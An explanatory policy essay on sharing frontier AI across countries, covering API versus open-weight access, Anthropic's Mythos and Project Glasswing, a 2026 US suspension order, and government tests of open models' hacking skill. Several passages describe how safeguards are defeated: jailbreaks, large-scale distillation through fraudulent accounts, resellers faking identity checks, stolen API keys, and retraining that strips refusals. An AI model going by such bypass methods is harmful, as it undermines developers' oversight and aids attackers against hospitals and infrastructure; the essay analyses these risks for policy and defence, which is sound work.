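# Sharing frontier AI internationally without spreading dangerous capabilities

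## What problem did Ho et al. find in sharing frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose models as those that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Few countries have companies that can build frontier systems, so most of the world will have to get them from somebody else. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) uses the term "benefit sharing" for efforts to support and speed up that access and the economic and social gains that come with it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described an international body that could do the sharing, called a Frontier AI Collaborative. It also described the main difficulty, which is that sharing AI could spread dangerous technology.

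Medical software shows the difficulty on a small scale, because AI has found security flaws in it for both defenders and attackers. Epic Systems sells the programs in which many American hospitals keep their patient records. In September 2026 its chief executive told a conference that Epic had used Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, to look for security flaws. The model found ways for an intruder to reach patient data undetected, and Epic paused some of its product development to repair them, as Hook reported in *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (2026). That same month, attackers used AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) against server software that research teams use to label medical scans. The agents found a flaw that the software's maintainers had not known about and took full control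 of a university's machine. A human operator chose the targets and the goal but left the methods to the agents, according to Amazon's investigators, cited in The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026).

The software differed, but each case took the same skill of reading code closely enough to notice a mistake its makers had missed. In April 2026 Anthropic judged an early version of Mythos too good at this for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead set out a plan to give eleven outside launch partners and some forty other organisations access to the model so that they could repair their systems first. Hospitals then asked why they had been left out. Health systems "need to be at the table", the chief digital officer of a Florida hospital group told Becker's Hospital Review for *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’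 on Anthropic’s Mythos*. A health ministry in a poor country would presumably have to wait even longer for access.

### Weights, services and dual use

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what it does. Finding the weights takes an enormous amount of computing, but copying them is as easy as copying any other large file. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model or train it further, which may remove safeguards the developer trained into it.

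A developer can keep a model's weights private and let others only use the model. With access through an application programming interface (API), customers send requests over the internet to a model running on computers the developer controls, and they receive only the answers. The developer can refuse a request, record it or close the account. Structured access is the broader term for this kind of controlled use, which is how Anthropic's Glasswing partners got Mythos. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights. This makes it an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

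A technology is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Wiaterek and Snoeij use the term for the overlap between civilian and military AI, which they count among the reasons governments restrict international sharing. Ho and colleagues use it more broadly, with examples including systems that advance drug discovery but can also invent dangerous chemicals, and systems that scan code for weaknesses. The spread of a dangerous capability to people who did not have it before is usually called proliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear weapons.

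### What the Collaborative was for

The 2023 paper had eleven authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and universities in Britain, Canada and the United States. It described four possible institutions: a scientific commission, a standards organisation, a joint project for safety research, and the Collaborative, which was the one that would give people access to AI. The Collaborative would be an international partnership of governments and companies, modelled loosely on the vaccine alliance Gavi or the international nuclear fuel bank. Since training frontier systems costs so much, it could contract for access with the companies that already had them, or pay those companies to develop what its members needed. Member states and international development programmes would fund it.

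Ho and colleagues gave it two possible objectives. One was to spread beneficial technology to groups that AI development would otherwise serve badly. Private companies' products might reflect the wrong values for these groups, lack the right languages or work poorly in their surroundings. They might also cost too much or come with too little access. Companies protect proprietary information by limiting what outsiders can do with a model, and those limits can rule out socially valuable uses. In discussing safety research, Ho and colleagues explain that researchers can develop tests for dangerous abilities through an API, but need a model's weights to study its internal workings. A university that wanted to rebuild a model around a language with few speakers might well find API access insufficient too.

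Ho et al. called the other objective legitimate international access to powerful AI, and described it as more speculative. Membership could be a reward for countries that accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A neutral coalition with strong AI of its own might make a race between states less dangerous, because falling behind would harm the loser less. The Collaborative could also use its systems for protective work, such as repairing security flaws in critical infrastructure, countering disinformation or checking that countries were complying with AI rules. Its experts would also get a head start in studying the threats likely to come from systems built by others.

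### Access is not the only shortage

Ho and colleagues doubted that fixing the supply problems of fit, price and depth would be enough. They wrote that the obstacles to benefiting from AI "run much deeper than access alone", and that a Collaborative aiming for global benefit would have to address education, infrastructure and the growth of local firms able to turn a model into something useful. That would be expensive, and they thought it unclear whether the same money would do more good in other kinds of development work.

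Later evidence partly supports that doubt. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the share of working-age people who used generative AI at 27.5 percent in the Global North, up from 24.7 percent in the second half of 2025. In the Global South, the share rose from 14.1 to 15.4 percent, according to Reframed's *Microsoft says South Africa’s AI adoption is growing*. The gap widened from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points in about half a year. Microsoft describes adoption in the North as growing more than twice as fast, which is true in percentage points. Relative to their starting levels, the two grew at fairly similar rates, about 11 percent in the North and 9 percent in the South.

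These estimates are rough for some countries. Our World in Data explains in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that they come from anonymised data from Microsoft's own platforms, scaled up to whole populations, and that countries with too little data get a regional average. But the broad picture does not depend on Microsoft alone. Bengio and colleagues put use above half the population in some countries and probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

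These figures count anyone who uses generative AI, including free chatbots, so much of the gap is in the use of products that people could in principle already open. Microsoft attributes the gap to poor access to electricity and the internet and a lack of digital skills, which a licence for a better model would not fix. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI reached a similar view in July 2026. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* summarises the panel's warning that the benefits will not spread equitably unless governments invest in infrastructure and human capacity. These obstacles lower the expected benefit of access alone, which matters when weighing that benefit against a risk. Access is still worth something, since a country with good universities and reliable power may lack only the model.

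### How success could spread danger

The 2023 paper describes the risk under the heading "Diffusion of dual-use technologies". The better the Collaborative achieves its purposes, the more danger it may spread. It has to give a great many people real use of advanced AI to spread the benefits, and it has to give a broad coalition control of cutting-edge systems to act as a legitimate holder of powerful AI. If the most powerful systems are general-purpose, dual-use and easy to copy, whatever the Collaborative shares for good ends can also serve bad ones, and it may not stay with the people who received it.

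Ho and colleagues describe a problem that arises if an AI system is both general-purpose and easy to copy. Both conditions are necessary. A narrow system that only reads chest X-rays could leak worldwide without much harm. A general system that nobody could copy could stay on guarded computers, where staff would monitor how people used it.

The evidence since 2023 for the generality part of the condition is fairly strong. Anthropic attributes Mythos's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Anthropic has a commercial interest in advertising that strength, but Mythos is not the only example. Google reported that its Gemini 4 Argon had found a critical flaw in hospital software used worldwide, according to Bruce (2026) in *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*. If the dangerous skill grows out of the useful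 one, a country cannot simply request a model that has only the useful skill, and someone has to add safeguards that work.

In a footnote, Ho et al. give two examples of why copying may be hard to prevent. It may be difficult to protect a widely deployed model from imitation, and difficult to secure the infrastructure that delivers it against attempts to copy the weights. To imitate a model, a rival collects many of its answers and trains another model on them, a technique known as distillation. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities. The paper cites Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers released in March 2023, in connection with this kind of cloning. Stealing the weights yields the whole model. Both kinds of copying can happen without anyone publishing anything. More users mean more answers for a rival to collect, and each additional site that holds the weights is another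 place to steal them from.

The footnote is also in tension with the complaint about shallow access. Companies restrict their APIs partly to prevent imitation, so a Collaborative that won deeper access for its members would weaken a restriction that slows copying. Ho and colleagues do not discuss this tension. The three failures of private supply are not equally safe to fix, because handing over a model's weights greatly increases what a user can extract from it, while a discount for poor countries changes that very little.

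Dangerous capabilities may spread even if frontier AI is not shared. Ho et al. cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and many governments and companies could afford to make their own. Ho et al. also note that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. If so, the Collaborative would only make a capability reach the wrong people sooner. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy permanently, but a weaker one for sharing immediately, because defenders can use the delay. Epic needed time to repair its software after Mythos found the flaws, and an attacker who had the same model on the same day could have tried to exploit them before the repairs were finished.

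### Why protection is the harder objective

Ho and colleagues concluded that AI systems able to protect meaningfully against dangerous AI "may pose an exceptional misuse risk", since engineers would probably build them from highly capable general-purpose models. Protection often requires the strongest models, unlike much of what else an underserved society might want from AI, such as translation or help with routine paperwork. For example, a system that finds security flaws in a power grid before attackers do must be roughly as good as the attackers' own tools, so it could also be used to attack the grid. Ho and colleagues were concerned about sharing not only the weights but also the source code and algorithms, from which a capable group might learn how to build another such system.

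The protective objective also calls for a broad coalition to control the system, so that the arrangement is legitimate. Every government in the coalition then has some claim on the system, and some of them may distrust one another. Project Glasswing avoided this problem in 2026 by doing similar protective work without a coalition. Anthropic kept the weights and chose who could use the model. Its launch partners were all American organisations, and it presented the work partly as a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. That may be a sensible way to get software repaired quickly, but it is very different from the neutral body described in the 2023 paper.

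Ho et al. first propose a clear mandate for the Collaborative. Members would have to understand the risks of present and future models well enough to accept limits on what they themselves could receive. These limits include restrictions on moving model weights, which make theft harder but do little to prevent imitation, since that requires only a model's answers. Ho et al. also suggest that the Collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that join a governance regime.

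Membership rules have drawbacks too. Excluding a state may shut out people whom the first objective was meant to reach, and who did not necessarily choose their government's intentions. Screening governments also does not stop criminal groups inside member countries, so the Collaborative must rely on whatever controls it places on individual users. And states will join a governance regime only if the reward is worth the concession, which pushes the Collaborative to offer the stronger systems that it has most reason to withhold.

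Ho and colleagues concluded that a Collaborative "may indeed be a viable way of spreading AI benefits", though perhaps not a competitive one compared with other development efforts, because poor societies lack much besides access to AI. They found it unclear whether a Collaborative would be a viable way to keep powerful AI under legitimate control. It would have to pursue technology powerful enough to improve international stability while keeping dangerous systems from proliferating. They did not claim to know whether any institution could do both.

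## Can access through an API share the benefits and hold back the dangers?

Ho and colleagues worried that dangerous people could copy a frontier system once a Collaborative had shared it. API access removes the simplest way of copying, because the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. Shevlane had argued for this arrangement a year earlier in *Structured Access* (2022). A trained model is information that people can copy and pass on, but it is also a tool that they can use without having a copy. A developer can therefore give people limited use of the model without giving them the weights.

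Publishing only part of the information does not work as well as API access. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. The Microsoft researchers who built it published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute for that code online had the whole chatbot, and everyone else had nothing they could use. Shevlane argues that people generally know either too little about a dual-use technology to use it at all or enough to use it for anything.

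### What the developer keeps and what the user gets

Under structured access, the developer keeps the model's weights and training code to itself. Because every request passes through its computers, it can decide who may use the model and for what. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, a language model that Shevlane used as an early example. It approved users before giving them access, and sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it forbade, such as spam, and those it would judge case by case. A developer can also filter requests and answers, cap the number of requests, watch for breaches of the rules and ban offenders. If an ability turns out to be dangerous, the developer can withdraw it, which matters because nobody can reliably forecast what people will do with a new model.

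These safeguards fail if users can alter the model or build their own version. Shevlane therefore adds controls on modification and reproduction, starting with keeping the weights secret. He thought developers could still offer much of the deeper access that some members of a Collaborative would want without handing over the weights. A university that wanted to train a model further on a local language could submit the change for the developer to vet. A safety researcher could send in a program that analyses the model's internal workings, and the developer would run it and return the results.

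The user would still need a working internet connection and the developer's consent at each step. Shevlane conceded that cloud services do not suit self-driving cars, which cannot count on being online. A rural clinic may have the same problem.

### How capabilities leak

Users can sometimes bypass a model's safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Testers from the company, the American and British governments, and other outside groups had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. They found no universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. But Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government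 directive to suspend access* (2026) that somebody will probably find one eventually, and that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant today. It tries instead to make bypasses narrow or expensive and to catch the successful ones by monitoring, so it keeps customers' data for 30 days. A foreign health ministry might reasonably hesitate to let an American company hold a month of its requests.

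Monitoring catches people who misuse models, but often late. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. The only misuse Anthropic found of its Fable or Mythos-class models was one case of distillation, and the other cases involved weaker models. This is encouraging, but it covers only the misuse Anthropic noticed, and Fable was publicly available for only about two months of that period.

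Distillation is harder to filter, because the requests need not look dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes an example prompt that asks for careful data analysis, as any customer might. Its purpose becomes clear only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. MiniMax was still collecting exchanges when Anthropic noticed. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

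The reported numbers then grew. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a June letter to American lawmakers, attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The periods overlap, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice.

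Three American security agencies made similar accusations that month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of how they develop AI. According to the agencies, Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, which would mean the copying took place within three months of Fable's release. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

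Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and cites distillation as a reason for export controls on chips. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much ability passed from one model to another. Large-scale distillation is probably happening, but it is much less clear how far the Chinese models depend on it.

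Distilled copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is a worry for a Collaborative. A company that distils Fable 5 does not get the hacking answers that Fable refuses to give, but it does get many examples of excellent coding and reasoning. Mythos's hacking skill came from these general strengths, so some of the dangerous ability may spread even when every filter works.

People also get around bans on accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and Uren, drawing on research by Zilan Qian, describes a grey market for it there. The customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, some of whom pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Resellers get past identity checks with fake documents, or travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the checks in person. Some keep prices down by selling logs of their customers'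 exchanges to companies that use them for distillation, so ordinary people shut out by the rules are helping to finance the copying. A similar market would probably grow up around a Collaborative that excluded whole countries.

Criminals can also get past customer vetting by stealing a legitimate customer's access. In one case in Anthropic's September report, attackers stole a company's API key, the password that lets its software use the model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

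Theft of the weights would be worse than any of this, because the thief could run the model without monitoring or risk of a ban. Shevlane counts strong defences against such theft among the basic precautions.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing applied these controls to Mythos, a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell openly. By the project's launch in April 2026, Mythos had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic, it had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own and other software.

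The slow part is now checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws. Three security organisations warned in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that attackers using AI are likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than defenders can patch them. A country that got Mythos but had few engineers would mostly get a long list of flaws it had too few people to fix, which supports Ho and colleagues' doubt about the value of access alone.

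On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing, provided they met its security requirements. The Financial Times named fourteen of the countries, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Eight are in Europe (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), and the other six are Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and New Zealand. The World Bank classes all of them except India as high-income, and none is in Africa or Latin America. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

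The selection criteria partly explain the list. Anthropic wanted organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The hospital system of a country with ten million people could hardly meet that standard. Lobbying may also have mattered. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months pressing Anthropic for access, and describes a similar vetting system at OpenAI. A ministry with no contacts at either company is presumably at a disadvantage.

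There is still a good argument for starting with large institutions. When the maintainers of FFmpeg repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, whether in Malawi or Germany, and none of them needs access to the model. Many of the new partners maintain software that organisations and governments around the world rely on, so their fixes spread a benefit of frontier AI widely without spreading the capability. But these fixes do nothing for software that a government wrote for its own tax office or clinics, which only that government is likely to check.

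Such a government, like anyone else outside the vetted group, could use the public model, Fable 5, for most general purposes, but it still needed Anthropic's approval for the protective work that Ho and colleagues had in mind. On 2 June, a week before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to hinder defenders, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. Fable's safeguards were apparently strong but not very precise. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios that they might also block some legitimate security work.

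Anthropic has since widened access in two ways. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains one of them, a change from August that lets business customers have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic reasons that most of the risk comes from users who can steer the model directly. This may be the most promising design for international sharing, because it shares the repairs but withholds most of the ability to attack. However, a list of flaws also helps an attacker if the same code runs on other people's machines, so somebody has to check who owns the code.

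In October Anthropic opened a larger verification programme to security professionals, with three levels of access. Anthropic says that all three include Mythos 5.1, a later version, and that the Glasswing partners are moving into a level called Specialized Access. Many more defenders can now apply, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

### The shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would have had to sort users by nationality on a service that many customers share, and that it switched both models off worldwide instead. Several accounts described the order as the first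 export control on particular AI models, after earlier controls on chips and other hardware. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls based on users' nationality.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a bypass of Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if the government recalled every company's models on such grounds, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic has a commercial interest in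 defending its product, but the government had so far given it only verbal evidence, which makes the decision hard for anyone else to assess.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that after the shutdown two American companies, the network equipment maker Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the preview version of Mythos they had been testing, while ENISA lost its access. Constantin concludes that the export rule, not merit, determined who kept access. Access partly returned on 26 June, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls. The US government kept a role in deciding who gets the less restricted model. In August, Anthropic was still expanding Glasswing with the government, and only to protectors of critical infrastructure that met strict security requirements.

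Uren thinks the order probably prevented distillation while it lasted, but only because it kept nearly everyone from using the models. He expects the grey market to adapt to anything short of a full ban.

### Dependence on whoever can withdraw access

Whoever can cut off access to a model to stop misuse can also cut off a foreign country that relies on it. ENISA belongs to a bloc of close American allies and had passed Anthropic's vetting, but neither protected it. A poorer country with less influence in Washington could expect no better treatment, and might face the threat of withdrawal in negotiations. How much an interruption matters depends on how the model is used. Eighteen days without a model that scans software for flaws is a nuisance, but a hospital that relied on a model for its daily work would need a backup. In June, it could have used Anthropic's other models, which the order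 did not affect.

Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers. He replied, in part, that handing out copies does not necessarily make power more equal. If shops sold modern handcuffs to everyone, the police would still be the ones with the right to arrest people. A copy also lets each user do as they like with the model but gives them no say in how others use it. For the public to have a say, some body must be able to set binding rules for developers, and Shevlane suggested that governments or independent civil society groups could do this.

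That is a fair answer to the idea that open copies make everybody equally powerful. It is less reassuring to foreign users after June 2026, when a government did step in. It was the developer's own government, which is not accountable to the people abroad who lost access. Shevlane also proposed a central organisation that would host models from many developers and decide who could use what. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it likewise suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work. An international body could give users more say, but American law would still apply to any model hosted on computers in the United States.

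The possibility of withdrawal is also why these users got access at all. In April Anthropic thought no existing safeguards made Mythos fit for general release. It could still admit some 200 organisations by June because it had vetted them, could monitor what they did and could cut off their access. If its only options had been to publish the weights or keep the model to itself, it would surely have kept it, and its partners would not have found those 10,000 flaws when they did. Under a rule that access must be irrevocable, countries would probably get dangerous models later or not at all.

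This is a convincing defence of revocable access for a limited period. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, the controls give defenders a head start, and a country that gets access late in that period receives little of that benefit.

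## What changes when the weights are published?

A country that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the model regardless of what the developer or its government later decides. The American order of June 2026, which cut off even a vetted European agency, gave other governments a good reason to want that independence. But the developer and its government also can't cut off anyone else who downloads the weights, including people who want to use the model for attacks.

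### What a poorer country gains

When the weights are published, a health ministry can run the model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send patient records abroad or have a foreign company store its requests for a month. A university can train the model further on a local language without submitting the change to anyone. Most governments and universities will never have the money to build a frontier model, as an article in Just Security points out, so they will adapt open ones to their own languages and laws. This is already happening in Southeast Asia, where the main regional models combine American and Chinese base models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes this mixture as a hedge against depending on either country.

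Published weights are usually free, but the computers needed to run them cost money. Anyone can run a very small model on a phone, but it would be too weak for an agent that does a day's office work. A ministry that wants a model near the frontier needs a data centre or a rented share of one, so it still depends on whoever supplies the chips. In 2025 Malaysia announced what it called sovereign AI, which turned out to be a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips. Sharma recounts that Malaysia retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced American chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

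Published weights also become outdated. Sharma argues that countries come to depend more on the next release than on the model they already have, and that Chinese companies give models away partly to sell related cloud services and chips. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns Europe that adopting Chinese open models uncritically would swap one dependency for another. The new dependency is milder, however, because if a supplier stops publishing, its users keep a model that goes out of date slowly, so they have time to look for another.

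### What the developer loses for good

A developer that publishes the weights can no longer monitor use, ban an attacker or withdraw the model. It can improve the safeguards in its next version, but not in the copies people already have. The published model keeps its trained refusals, but anyone with the weights can often train them out easily. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached the same conclusion when it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A user who hosts a model can get around its safeguards, however well they resist clever prompts.

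Some users weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which ordinary further training damaged a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the change. A university that adapts a model to its own language could therefore publish a version that refuses less than the original without knowing it. Licence terms are a weak substitute for technical control. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

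The leading open models have weak refusals to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its successor, GLM-5.3, has some safeguards, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past them with simple techniques between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. Better refusals would probably stop casual misuse, but not a group able to retrain the model.

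### How far behind open models are

How much this matters depends on what open models can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied their hacking abilities in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models to find which ones they matched.

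AISI first tested the models on 70 tasks, each requiring one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit on how much text it could process per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

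The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from first access to complete control, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older and weaker Anthropic model. AISI concluded that the best open models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

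The open models were also cheaper. One run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Low prices help poor ministries check their own software, but also help criminals try many targets. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

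AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The 4-to-7-month lag applies only to hacking and may not hold for biology.

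### Did the lag hold for April's models?

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Adding 4 to 7 months would put open models of the same strength between August and November 2026, but AISI warned against this sort of calculation. Its results came from comparisons with closed models released up to February, and it said they did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jumps.

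Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a little over three months after Mythos Preview appeared. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had already tested a hosted version of the model, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one run in ten. GLM-5.2 had averaged step 11. In April, AISI had found that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three runs in ten, so Kimi K3's average was about halfway between those of the other two models.

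Kimi K3 did much worse at the hardest part of writing an attack. The two institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It used none of them to gain the ability to run any program on the victim's machine, which is the worst outcome for a victim, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20. The security firm Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model kept long attacks going more reliably than GLM-5.2 but solved nothing in the hardest set.

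GLM-5.3 followed in August, at the early end of the predicted period. Fasano and colleagues say that, like Mythos Preview, it has strong abilities to build complete attacks by itself. Epoch AI, an independent research group, rates it lower. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, around January or February, before Mythos. Both assessments can be right, since GLM-5.3 may be able to build complete attacks as Mythos does, but less often or less well. The calculation predicted fairly well when open models would start building complete attacks, but it is a poor basis for saying they had caught up.

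A model with published weights can be dangerous even if it lags behind the leading models. When Mozilla publishes the code that fixes a flaw in Firefox, some time passes before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do this without help for about $1,000 of computing, producing an attack that could steal passwords from someone who merely opened a web page. This complicates the case for sharing fixes while withholding the model. Everyone benefits from a fix eventually, but for the first few days it can also guide attackers, and offices that install updates slowly are exposed the longest.

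Closed models have also improved. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models with their safeguards against hacking switched off solved a much better defended network in every completed run, and found routes that AISI had not planted. Organisations that can use such models for defence may stay ahead of attackers who use open ones, but that does not protect a hospital without access.

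Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI, and AISI endorses that advice because the time to prepare is short. A hospital can at least invest in basic security without access to a frontier model.

### The argument over open weights

Human rights groups defend open weights mainly as a way to be independent. *Openness in AI development*, by Giandana Gigena (2026) for the digital rights group Access Now, presents openness as a route to long-term independence and more human control over AI. Alex Gladstein's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, argues that open weights matter for dissidents. A protester who plans a march with ChatGPT leaves a record on a company's computers that the company may have to give to a government. Closed models also generally require a card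 from a bank that the company trusts, which rules out billions of people. Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, has seen activists it trained to use AI build software that they could not have paid anyone to write.

This is a strong argument for private use, but a government that wants to watch its citizens can also download the model, and no developer can then cut off its access. Gladstein also concedes that the models a dissident could run on a phone are still too weak for the agents activists need. His argument therefore supports publishing small, efficient models more clearly than publishing the strongest ones.

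The technology industry has put more weight on competition. More than 230 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July. They argue that open models lower prices, keep customers from being locked into one supplier, and let many researchers look for faults. They admit that open weights carry real risks, but say that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Tech Policy Press traces the campaign to reports that American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation.

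The signatories have much to gain. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. OpenAI and Google signed while keeping their best models closed. Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not sign. Still, the point about defenders is fair for countries that Project Glasswing left out. A ministry that Anthropic would not admit can download GLM-5.3 and scan its tax software, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model can help defenders. But attackers got the model on the same day as defenders, whereas Glasswing's partners had months to make repairs.

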